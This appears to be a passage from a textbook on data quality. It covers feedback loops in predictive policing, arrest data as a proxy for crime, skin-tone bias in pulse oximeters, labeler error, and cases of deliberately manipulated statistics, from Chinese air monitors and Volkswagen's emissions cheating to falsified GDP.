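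Now suppose the north has 110 offenses and the south 100, and the patrols start out evenly divided. The first year's records contain 55 offenses in the north and 50 in the south, so the north gets 52.4% of the patrols, which matches its share of crime. But the north then has more patrols, and each still finds 10% more offenses than a patrol in the south, so the ratio of northern to southern patrols grows by another 10% each year. After ten years the north gets 72% of the patrols, and after 25 years more than 91%.

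Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study this process with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for recorded crime in one district and black balls for recorded crime in the other. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the police go to the district of that color. If they discover a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. With r red and b black balls, and chances λ₁ and λ₂ of discovering a crime on a visit, the probability that the next new ball is red is

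rλ₁ / (rλ₁ + bλ₂)

If the two districts have equal crime, this reduces to r/(r + b), the current share of red balls, so the urn has no tendency to move toward an even split. The share eventually settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine which values are likely. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the final share of red will usually be within about five points of 60%.

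If crime is even slightly higher in one district, as in Ensign and colleagues' example of 10% and 11% crime rates, that district's share tends toward 100% in the very long run. The shift is slow in the basic urn because old balls never leave, so each new one matters less. At those two rates, going from an even split to 90 to 10 would take roughly 30 billion times as many balls of the leading color as there were at the start. In the example with yearly records, the same shift takes 23 years because the department uses only the latest year's data. The speed of the loop therefore depends heavily on how long old data continues to count, and real software tends to favor recent data.

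Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from anywhere. Let a and b now be the daily crime rates in the two districts, and suppose that discovered and reported crimes both follow these rates and count equally. The first district's long-run share of patrols, x, then satisfies

x = (xa + a) / (xa + (1 − x)b + a + b)

where the top counts new records from the first district and the bottom counts all new records. For two areas of Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues used estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. With discovered crimes alone it ends up with all of them, but with residents' reports included it gets about 60%. The remaining error is small, though the calculation assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

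To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered crimes before they reach the software, and discarding a larger share from districts that police visit more often. In the example with equal crime, the department would keep 40% of the 60 northern records and 60% of the 40 southern ones, which leaves 24 from each. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

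In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, the correction brought the predictions close to the right ratio on average, although they remained noisy. The correction works only if every district gets some patrols and patrols are equally good at finding crime in each one. If drug dealing happens on the street in one district and indoors in the other, the corrected records will still be wrong. The urn model also leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime, which is usually why they are sent.

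### Drug arrests in Oakland

PredPol uses a method from earthquake research. It gives each area a basic rate of crime and temporarily raises that rate after every recorded incident, as if crimes had aftershocks. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of this algorithm on Oakland's 2010 drug crime records. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with the city's demographic data.

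Estimated drug users were spread across most of Oakland, but arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighborhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, its confidence in those locations increased.

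The study shows what such software can do with one-sided records, not what happened in Oakland. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac had none of PredPol's predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies haven't released their raw data. The comparison is also imperfect because the survey measures drug use, while police may be responding to open dealing, which could be more concentrated than use. That could explain part of the gap, but hardly a ratio of 200 to 1.

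The Markup analyzed millions of predictions that PredPol had sent to police departments and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods. Without an independent count of crime in those places, we can't tell from that pattern how many of the predictions were wrong.

### Arrests for violent crime

Drug offenses are an extreme case because they rarely have a victim who calls the police. Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime a much better proxy for offending. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest in these cases, and the racial makeup of people arrested roughly matches what victims say about their attackers in a national survey.

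Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, 2021) tested this with about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

| Offense | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within a state |
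|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Arrests come closest to a fair record of offending for murder, where most cases lead to an arrest and the racial gap in offenders' chance of arrest is small within states. The gap is similarly small for rape, but about three quarters of the incidents known to police lead to no arrest, so the lack of an arrest is weak evidence that a person has not offended. For robbery and assault, White offenders were clearly more likely to be arrested, the opposite of the disparity critics of policing usually fear. For drug and traffic offenses, which police mostly discover themselves, earlier research cited by Fogliato and colleagues finds a higher risk of arrest for racial minorities.

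Much of the racial gap in arrest rates for assault comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Black and White offenders were arrested at similar rates within each area, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders. If two people, one in each city, both have a 40% chance of committing another assault, then at these rates their chances of being arrested for it are about 10% in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. A model trained on new arrests would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

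The data don't show why arrest rates are lower in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some departments may also fail to submit incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the association between race and arrest changed in size and even direction depending on which incidents they included, so they draw no conclusion about the effect of race. Their results are compatible with the national match between arrests and victims' accounts, because errors in different places can cancel out in a national average but still distort predictions about individuals.

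*Man and machine*, a review of research on risk scores, rates studies as more reliable when they use outcomes such as missed court dates, which don't depend on how many police officers are on the street. Many studies still count new arrests or convictions, and the review concludes that the evidence isn't solid enough to say which scores predict best.

### Field tests and victims' reports

The main evidence in favor of predictive policing comes from Los Angeles. In 2015 George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol, reported a randomized trial in which officers followed the software's map on some days and a crime analyst's map on others. The software correctly predicted more crimes than the analysts did. Patrols using its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik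 and Mohler reported that each racial and ethnic group made up about the same share of arrests during the trial whichever map officers used.

This is evidence against the idea that the software necessarily makes arrests more biased. But the analysts worked from police records too, so the trial couldn't detect a bias that both maps shared. The trial also dealt with burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so it provides little evidence about a feedback loop in drug arrests.

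Other tests have been less encouraging. A RAND Corporation experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant fall in property crime. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in the predicted areas were associated with 31% less property crime, but the areas were so small and had so few crimes that the difference could have been due to chance. In 2023 The Markup compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there, and fewer than 100 matched. None of these tests ran long enough to show whether a department's records drifted away from actual crime, so the evidence for a runaway loop still comes mostly from models and simulations.

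Software that uses only victims' reports avoids most of the loop, but victims don't report everything. Police learned of only about two in five violent victimizations in the United States in 2019, as Fogliato and colleagues note. If two districts have 100 burglaries each, and residents report 60 in one and 30 in the other, the first will appear to have twice as many. Ensign and colleagues' correction can't fix this, because the difference doesn't come from patrols.

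Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) used survey data from Bogotá, Colombia, to simulate how crime-prediction software is affected when the share of crimes that victims report varies between districts. The software shifted some predicted hot spots from districts with a lot of crime but few reports to districts with more reports but no more crime. The researchers could detect this error, which police records alone would not have revealed, because the survey also asked people about crimes they hadn't reported.

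## When do instruments and labellers err more for some than for others?

A questionnaire, device or human judge may be more accurate for some people than for others, which can make comparisons between them misleading. Even when everyone's values are equally unreliable, random error can distort the observed relationship between two variables.

### How random error flattens a slope

Suppose every extra hour of weekly exercise adds 2 points to a person's score on a fitness test. A researcher who doesn't know this asks many people how long they exercise and then tests their fitness. Let x be someone's true hours and y their score. The questionnaire supplies w = x + u, where u is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with the person's true hours or fitness. If the researcher fits a straight line that predicts y from w, its slope will be close to

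true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If true hours have a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, the slope is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Each hour of exercise seems to add only 1.6 points.

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. The slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error is unrelated to fitness, so it leaves the covariance unchanged, but it adds to the variance and so shrinks the slope. Many of the people who report the most exercise overstated it, and they are less fit than their answers suggest. A million more respondents would only give a more precise estimate of 1.6. The same kind of error in the fitness scores would make the slope less precise but wouldn't bias it.

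Asking everyone twice and averaging the answers would halve the error variance and raise the slope to 1.78, but only if the errors in the two answers are independent. They are not independent if some people always exaggerate.

Attenuation can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose people in one town exercise an hour more than people in another, and therefore score 2 points higher. A researcher who adjusts for reported hours will attribute 1.6 points to exercise and the other 0.4 to something else about the town. If the questionnaire works worse in the second town, perhaps because of a poor translation, the error variance there might be 4 instead of 1. The slope would then be 1.6 in the first town and 1.0 in the second, so exercise would falsely appear to have less effect in the second.

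### Equal rates, unequal detection

Differential error can do more than weaken a relationship. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each. Doctors detect a disease in 90% of the people who have it in group A but only 60% in group B, and they never diagnose it in anyone healthy.

| Effect of the error | True cases in A | True cases in B | Recorded cases in A | Recorded cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
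| Creates a difference | 200 | 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Hides a difference | 200 | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Reverses a difference | 200 | 250 | 180 | 150 |

The records alone can't show which of these has happened, because perfect detection could also produce any of the recorded figures. If doctors had detected 60% of cases in both groups, both counts would have been too low, but their ratio would have been right.

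That protection disappears when there are false positives. Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B have the disease, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both. It will be positive for 6.7% of group A and 5.9% of group B. Most of these positive results come from healthy people, so the test makes the disease look only 15% more common in group A, when it is actually twice as common.

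### Measuring oxygen with light

The pulse oximeter is a well-studied example of differential error. It is a small clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. The most accurate method is to analyze blood drawn from an artery, but that is slow and painful, so hospitals rely on the clip for most readings.

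The clip emits red and infrared light. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less of the red light and more of the infrared than blood without oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light that gets through dips with the pulse. The device calculates

R = (red dip / average red light) / (infrared dip / average infrared light)

and converts it into a saturation reading with the formula C₁ − C₂ × R. Manufacturers find the two constants by comparing R with blood samples from volunteers. With constants of 110 and 25, for example, an R of 0.60 gives a reading of 95%.

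Dividing by the average light doesn't completely remove the effect of skin color. It would if skin blocked the same share of red light at every wavelength. If that share were half, both the dip and the average would halve, and R would stay the same. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that the light-emitting diodes in these devices produce a range of wavelengths, and that melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter ones. The red light that passes through dark skin therefore has a longer average wavelength, at which oxygen makes less difference to how much light the blood absorbs. This lowers R and raises the reading. In the example, if R fell from 0.60 to 0.56, the reading would rise from 95% to 96%.

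Two experiments support this explanation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that, in live pigs, pigmented skin weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports a pilot study of a prototype that used lasers, whose light has a very narrow range of wavelengths. The prototype's readings hardly differed by skin tone, whereas the difference in ordinary devices' readings grew as oxygen fell.

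According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the calibration constants fit light skin best. But recruiting mostly dark-skinned volunteers would make the readings too low for people with light skin and cause false alarms. More diverse data can improve a model trained on data from too few women with heart attacks, but here it would only change who gets the wrong reading.

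### Twice as many missed cases

Laboratory studies had reported the problem long before Michael Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2020. Sjoding's team compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. One set of paired measurements came from patients receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, and the other came from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table shows how often patients with a fairly reassuring reading, between 92% and 96%, had a true saturation below 88%.

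| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

At Michigan, adjusting for age, sex and the condition of the patient's heart and circulation hardly changed the result. But the researchers relied on the race listed in patients' records and didn't measure skin tone. The percentages also apply only to patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial blood test, and those patients were probably sicker than most.

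Small errors are enough to produce such a gap. In pooled figures that Benner and colleagues took from recent research, readings were on average 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 points too high for White patients, and the standard deviations of the error were 4.48 and 3.80 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a Black patient with a reading of 94% has a 14% chance of a true saturation below 88%, compared with 7% for a White patient. The Black patient's chance would be 10% if the groups differed only in average error and 11% if they differed only in spread. The larger random error therefore contributes about as much to the gap as the larger average error does.

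Missed low oxygen can delay treatment. Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues reported in 2022 on COVID-19 patients in the Johns Hopkins hospitals, who qualified for certain drugs once their oxygen saturation fell to 94%. They estimated that staff recognized Black patients' eligibility at a 29% lower rate than White patients'. In a 2023 follow-up, patients whose need for treatment had gone unrecognized were more likely to be readmitted, whatever their race, but not more likely to die in hospital. In other hospital records, patients with hidden low oxygen had more organ failure and deaths, even though they had at first seemed about as ill as other patients. Those patients may have differed in ways that were not recorded, so it is unclear how many deaths the misleading readings caused.

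Errors in oximeter readings can also affect diagnoses. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to count how often a person's breathing falters. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that, of the breathing events visible in airflow, oxygen-based scoring found about 20% fewer in Black participants than in White participants. Moderate sleep apnea usually starts at 15 events an hour. If a White patient scores 18, a Black patient with the same breathing might score about 14 and be diagnosed with mild apnea. Device error may not explain the whole gap, because a pause in breathing can also lower one person's oxygen more than another's.

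### What changes when researchers measure skin tone

Newer studies measure skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded race. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given COVID-19 patients to use at home. The study collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin, depending on the model.

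The health service had told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or less, the model with the largest gap between skin tones gave readings above 94% for patients with dark skin 62% of the time, compared with 27% for patients with light skin. False alarms, however, were less common with dark skin.

All five oximeter models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high. Dark skin raised the readings, so it made the error worse for patients in danger but could make it smaller for patients who were doing well. Martin and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say that oximeters work worse on dark skin.

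The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Half of all readings were at least 1.7 points too low, and the underestimate was about half a point smaller for dark skin than for light skin. On average error alone, the devices were therefore more accurate on dark skin. But about a fifth of readings were too high, and these were more likely to come from patients with dark skin. A reading that is too low leads to an unnecessary check, while one that is too high can leave a patient without oxygen.

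The bias also depends on the device. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on healthy volunteers whose oxygen levels the researchers lowered in a laboratory. Only 11 oximeters read higher on dark skin across the whole range of oxygen levels. In October 2025 the manufacturer Masimo announced that its oximeter had missed no cases of low oxygen in 50 intensive care patients (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). This result is encouraging, but a device that missed low oxygen in 5% of such patients would have about an 8% chance of missing none in a sample of 50.

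### A standard that overlooks the problem

Regulators have mostly judged oximeters by a single figure, the accuracy root mean square, which combines the average error with the spread:

√(average error² + standard deviation²)

Suppose a pulse oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. On light skin its average error is zero, so its root-mean-square error is 3.0. On dark skin it reads 1.5 points too high on average, which raises the root-mean-square error only to 3.35. Both are below the limit of 4 in the 2017 international standard. But if a patient's true saturation is 90%, the chance of a reading above 92% is 25% on light skin and 43% on dark skin. Martin and colleagues point out that the standard requires tests on only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone.

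The US Food and Drug Administration recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with different skin tones, but many seem to have ignored this. Since 2016, only 25% of the public summaries for newly cleared oximeters have contained any term related to race, ethnicity or skin color, according to an analysis described by Sleep Review, a trade magazine.

The FDA's draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), call for tests on at least 150 people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error should differ between groups by less than 3.5 points when true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above that. Martin and colleagues consider the second limit too loose because, in their study, differences of up to 1.5 points accompanied large differences in missed cases.

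Manufacturers have also objected, but for other reasons. One of their associations asked the FDA to withdraw the draft and work toward a common international standard, saying that many of its recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale, according to RAPS, an organization for regulatory professionals. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 21 of the 34 devices met the criteria expected in the new international standard, but only one met those expected from the FDA. With groups as small as the study's 24 volunteers, 18 devices could pass or fail depending on who took part, which supports the FDA's call for larger tests. The recommendations were still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) listed finishing them among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming fiscal year.

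### People as measuring instruments

Many datasets depend on human judgment instead of a device. For example, companies pay people to mark online comments as offensive or harmless and train models on their answers. Even if a developer has chosen the right label, the people who assign it may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge tweets written in African American English. Those whose instructions drew attention to the dialect were less likely to call the tweets offensive. If the better-informed judgment is the right one, ordinary labeling overstates how often speakers of this dialect are offensive.

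Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement. Their framework separates the property a label should capture from the cognitive, contextual and social factors that also influence it. In its first version, the tendency of labeler i to label item j correctly on occasion t is

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ its difficulty, ρᵢ the labeler's lasting habits and abilities, and σᵢⱼₜ passing circumstances such as tiredness. Another function turns the sum into a probability. The second version allows for several valid answers by replacing the shared truth μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the labeler's own stable interpretation of the item.

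| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Difficulty (β) | Two labelers both mark a false claim that coffee cures depression as "unverifiable" |
| Labeler (ρ) | A labeler without medical knowledge repeatedly marks a true claim about vitamin D as false |
| Circumstances (σ) | A labeler who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth gets it wrong once |
| Interpretation (δ) | One labeler always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does |

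In the coffee example, the two labelers agree completely and are both wrong. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that labels are accurate. Without further information, combining several imperfect labels can't remove an error they all share.

### Four labelers and 500 pairs of sentences

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on an existing dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four labelers had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained why. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The researchers could therefore distinguish a labeler who disagreed with the others from one who no longer accepted their own answer.

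The researchers first treated the consensus label as the truth. Sentence length and shared words explained almost none of the errors, but ambiguity raised the odds of an error ninefold. By the model's estimates, the chance of an error rises from about 6% for a clear item to about 35% for an ambiguous one. Part of this effect came from the method, because the researchers had used the labels themselves to decide which items were ambiguous.

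They then counted an answer as an error only if the labeler later rejected it. By this measure, errors varied a lot between labelers but hardly at all between items. In the model, a typical labeler would reject about 7% of their own answers, compared with about 2% for someone one standard deviation more consistent than average and 21% for someone one standard deviation less consistent. Labelers disagreed with one another about ambiguous items but were less likely to reject their own answers to them.

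A third model covered which reviewers accepted which labelers' answers. In a typical case, reviewers accepted about 90% of answers. Differences between reviewers accounted for a variance of 1.16, compared with 0.94 for differences between items, 0.23 for particular pairs of labeler and reviewer, and 0.02 for differences between labelers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits the idea of several individual truths better than that of a single shared truth.

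This conclusion seems too strong. By the paper's own criteria, a task with several truths should show far more variation from labelers and pairs than from items, but here they accounted for less. Most of the support comes from differences between reviewers, but a strict reviewer and a lenient one may understand a sentence the same way. The estimates are also imprecise because only four people took part. The paper notes that two labelers might agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training. The results show more convincingly that labeling errors have a structure, which a model that treats all disagreement as random noise would miss.

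### Should a dataset keep the disagreement?

Developers usually settle disagreements between labellers by majority vote. Suppose ten people judge a comment about a religious minority. Six find it harmless, and four, all members of that minority, find it offensive. The comment is then labelled "harmless", just as if all ten had agreed. If the developer had hired two more members of the minority instead of two of the others, the label might have been "offensive". Researchers who regard disagreement as information would keep all ten answers, or at least their proportions, and train models to predict how opinion divides.

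Chew and colleagues recommend this when the differences between labelers are stable and the question is partly about values. When a question has a single right answer, they would spend the money on clearer instructions and less ambiguous items. Even then, disagreement can show which items are hard.

Even when labellers disagree, a decision still needs one standard. A moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up, and people who write similar comments can fairly expect similar treatment, whoever reviews them. Chew and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't resolve this tension between consensus and pluralism.

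Someone must choose a standard, but it need not be the majority vote of the labelers. A website could delete any comment that at least 30% of labelers find offensive, or give more weight to the answers of the people a comment is about. Both rules treat similar comments alike, and both require the labelers' individual answers, which are lost if the dataset keeps only the majority vote. If the website later changes its rule, it can apply the new one to the old answers without paying for new labels.

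Keeping proportions also requires many labelers, because small groups estimate them poorly. If 40% of all potential labelers would find a comment offensive, an estimate from a random group of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and one from a group of three by about 28. If a rule deletes comments that at least 30% of labelers find offensive, and only three labelers are used, a single objection is enough to delete this comment. That would happen 78% of the time.

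## Who manipulates data at the source, and how is it found out?

Unlike the accidental errors of oximeters and labelers, *manipulation* is the deliberate alteration of data, or of what gets measured, to change the conclusion people draw. The people who can do this most easily are often those who supply the records, and many have a reason to. A mayor whose promotion depends on clean air may also control the city's air monitors, and a teacher whose job depends on test scores may collect the answer sheets.

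### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, quote the psychologist Donald Campbell's classic 1976 statement of the problem. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Either harm can occur without the other. A teacher who changes students' answers makes the scores false, though the lessons may have been fine. Scores can also be real while the education gets worse, as when a school drops history to make time for test practice.

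The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, made a narrower point in 1975. British officials had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the growth of the money supply, but the relationship broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law applies even when nobody lies, and it also covers developers who tune an AI model to a test. Both laws are about people responding to pressure, unlike the feedback loop in police patrols, which can run without anyone wanting a particular result.

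Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be. A simple model helps with that. Suppose an official can take m points off a city's reported pollution. Each point is worth b to the official's career, while the expected punishment, cm²/2, grows faster than the lie. The official's net gain is

bm − cm²/2

which is largest when m = b/c. Officials therefore lie more when the reward is larger and less when the punishment is more severe or more likely. If b/c differs between cities, their ranking can be wrong too. A city that has a true level of 150 and takes off 50 will look cleaner than one that has a true level of 120 and takes off 10.

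Rewards often depend on a threshold, which can make manipulation easier to spot. In the 2000s, Chinese cities got credit for every "blue-sky day", when an air pollution index was at 100 or below. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang (2014) found that about half the cities they studied had a suspicious break in their reported figures at 100, with too many days just below it and too few just above. Weather and traffic would not cause a break at exactly that number. This test needs no second measurement, but it can only detect manipulation near the threshold, so a city that lowered every reading by a quarter would pass.

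### Five ways to change a figure

The most direct way to manipulate data is to enter false figures. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials were afraid to admit that they couldn't meet Mao's demands for more grain, so they overstated their harvests. Their superiors exaggerated the figures further, until the reported harvest for 1958 was 50% higher than the real one. Four levels of officials each adding about 11% could have produced that gap. Chan and colleagues recount that the government sold millions of tons of rice abroad based on these figures, and that around 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

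False entries can leave traces because inventing realistic data is hard. To detect cheating by teachers in Chicago's public schools, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where many students had given the same unlikely series of answers. They estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The true share could be higher because teachers who changed answers more carefully could have escaped detection.

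People can also tamper with the instrument. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an got into an air monitoring station and stuffed cotton gauze into the equipment. A court later jailed several of those involved. The monitor accurately measured the air that had passed through the cotton, so comparing the database with the monitor's readings would not have revealed the tampering.

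People can also manipulate data by leaving the instrument alone and changing what it measures. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the conditions of an official emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show what the cars emitted in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment.

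Reclassification keeps every event in the records but moves some to a more convenient category. Around 1970, the police in Washington, D.C., counted a theft among serious crimes only if the stolen goods were worth at least $50. David Seidman and Michael Couzens (1974) found that after a new police chief pressured commanders to reduce crime, officers valued a smaller share of thefts at $50 or more. Deliberate undervaluation is hard to prove in any single case, because the value of a used bicycle is a matter of judgment. It can be detected only when the valuations of many thefts change at once, just after the pressure begins.

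Suppression keeps a correct figure from being published. The Soviet census of 1937 counted 162 million people, but Stalin had claimed 168 million. As Chan and colleagues describe, Stalin had census officials shot or sent to Siberia, and the next census, in 1939, reported 171 million. Such punishment also gives the officials' successors a reason to falsify their figures.

Governments can also suppress other people's figures. Argentina's official inflation rate in 2011 was around 10%, while independent sources put it at 25% or more. That year the government fined private economists for publishing their own estimates. Alberto Cavallo (2013) calculated inflation using prices collected from supermarkets' websites and found a rate in Argentina nearly three times the official one. The same method roughly reproduced the official rates in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, so a fault in the method,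 such as online prices rising faster than prices in shops, is an unlikely explanation for Argentina's gap.

### Chinese air monitors before and after automation

The best evidence of tampering with air quality figures comes from China, where there was a change in who handled them. The central government judged local officials partly by pollution readings that local governments supplied. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone has to rely on a person who knows more and wants something different. As part of its "war on pollution", the central government introduced monitors that transmitted their readings automatically.

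In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across, just before and just after cities automated their monitoring. They made 654 separate comparisons, using the fact that cities switched on different days. Their method, regression discontinuity, estimates the level that readings were approaching from each side of the switch, taking account of the weather. Pollution varies from day to day, but there is no reason for it to jump on the day a city changes its monitoring system, so a jump in reported pollution is probably caused by the reporting.

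Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately with the new monitors and stayed higher. If officials had been reporting some fraction of the true level and the new monitors report all of it, that fraction was 1/1.35, or 74%, so the old figures were about 26% too low. A city with a true level of 90 micrograms per cubic meter would have reported 67 and appeared to meet the legal limit of 70.

This calculation assumes that the air itself didn't change. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the original results from the same data and found that they held up under several other ways of handling the weather. They also checked satellite measurements of how strongly particles in the air block light, and found no jump on the day of automation in the full sample. When they used different weather data, part of the sample showed some sign of a jump, but it was too small to matter. Satellites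 are a fairly rough check because they observe the whole column of air rather than the air people breathe, but a real rise of 35% should still have been visible.

The new monitors might also have given higher readings for technical reasons, but that would probably have raised the figures by similar proportions everywhere. In the working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities where the air had been dirtier. Officials in dirty cities had more to hide, so this pattern fits manipulation better than a difference between instruments. It also means that the old figures understated the gap between clean and dirty cities.

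The false figures seem to have affected how people protected themselves. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Such searches strongly predict purchases, so Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had bought too little protection because they didn't know how bad the air was. Some of the increase may have come from publicity about the new monitors rather than from their readings, but in either case people were looking for protection they could have used earlier.

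Automation made one kind of manipulation much harder but did not prevent others. The officials in Xi'an put their gauze into a station that was already part of the automated network. They could no longer rewrite its readings, so they interfered with the air going in.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Air quality data in the United States can make the air look slightly cleaner than it is, even when the instruments are accurate and the entries honest. Many official monitors used to measure only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance, so polluters and local governments knew which days would be measured.

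In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days in the same places. Monitoring every sixth day covers each day of the week equally often, so weekly patterns in traffic and factory activity can't explain a difference. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle either. The satellite measure of particles was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of violating the federal standard.

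Cities were also more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days. Such warnings ask people to drive less and companies to cut emissions, so Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. A city can defend a warning on any day when the air is bad, so the pattern shows up only across many days, and it doesn't prove that any particular warning was strategic.

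This is selection bias, because the monitored days are cleaner than the rest. If pollution at ground level followed the satellite measure, and five days out of six were 1.6% dirtier than the monitored ones, the official average would be about 1.3% too low. That is tiny compared with the 26% in China, but it could still mean that a city recorded as just below the legal limit is actually above it. Measuring every day removes the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days.

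### Night lights and reported growth

Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, is much harder to check than air pollution because no instrument measures it. Governments add it up from thousands of surveys, tax records and estimates, and in many countries nobody else has the information to repeat the calculation. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) used satellite images of the Earth at night to look for signs of exaggeration. Places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake the light.

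Let L be the growth of a country's night lights and g the true growth of its economy, and suppose that g = βL. A government that exaggerates growth by a fraction σ will report

(1 + σ)βL

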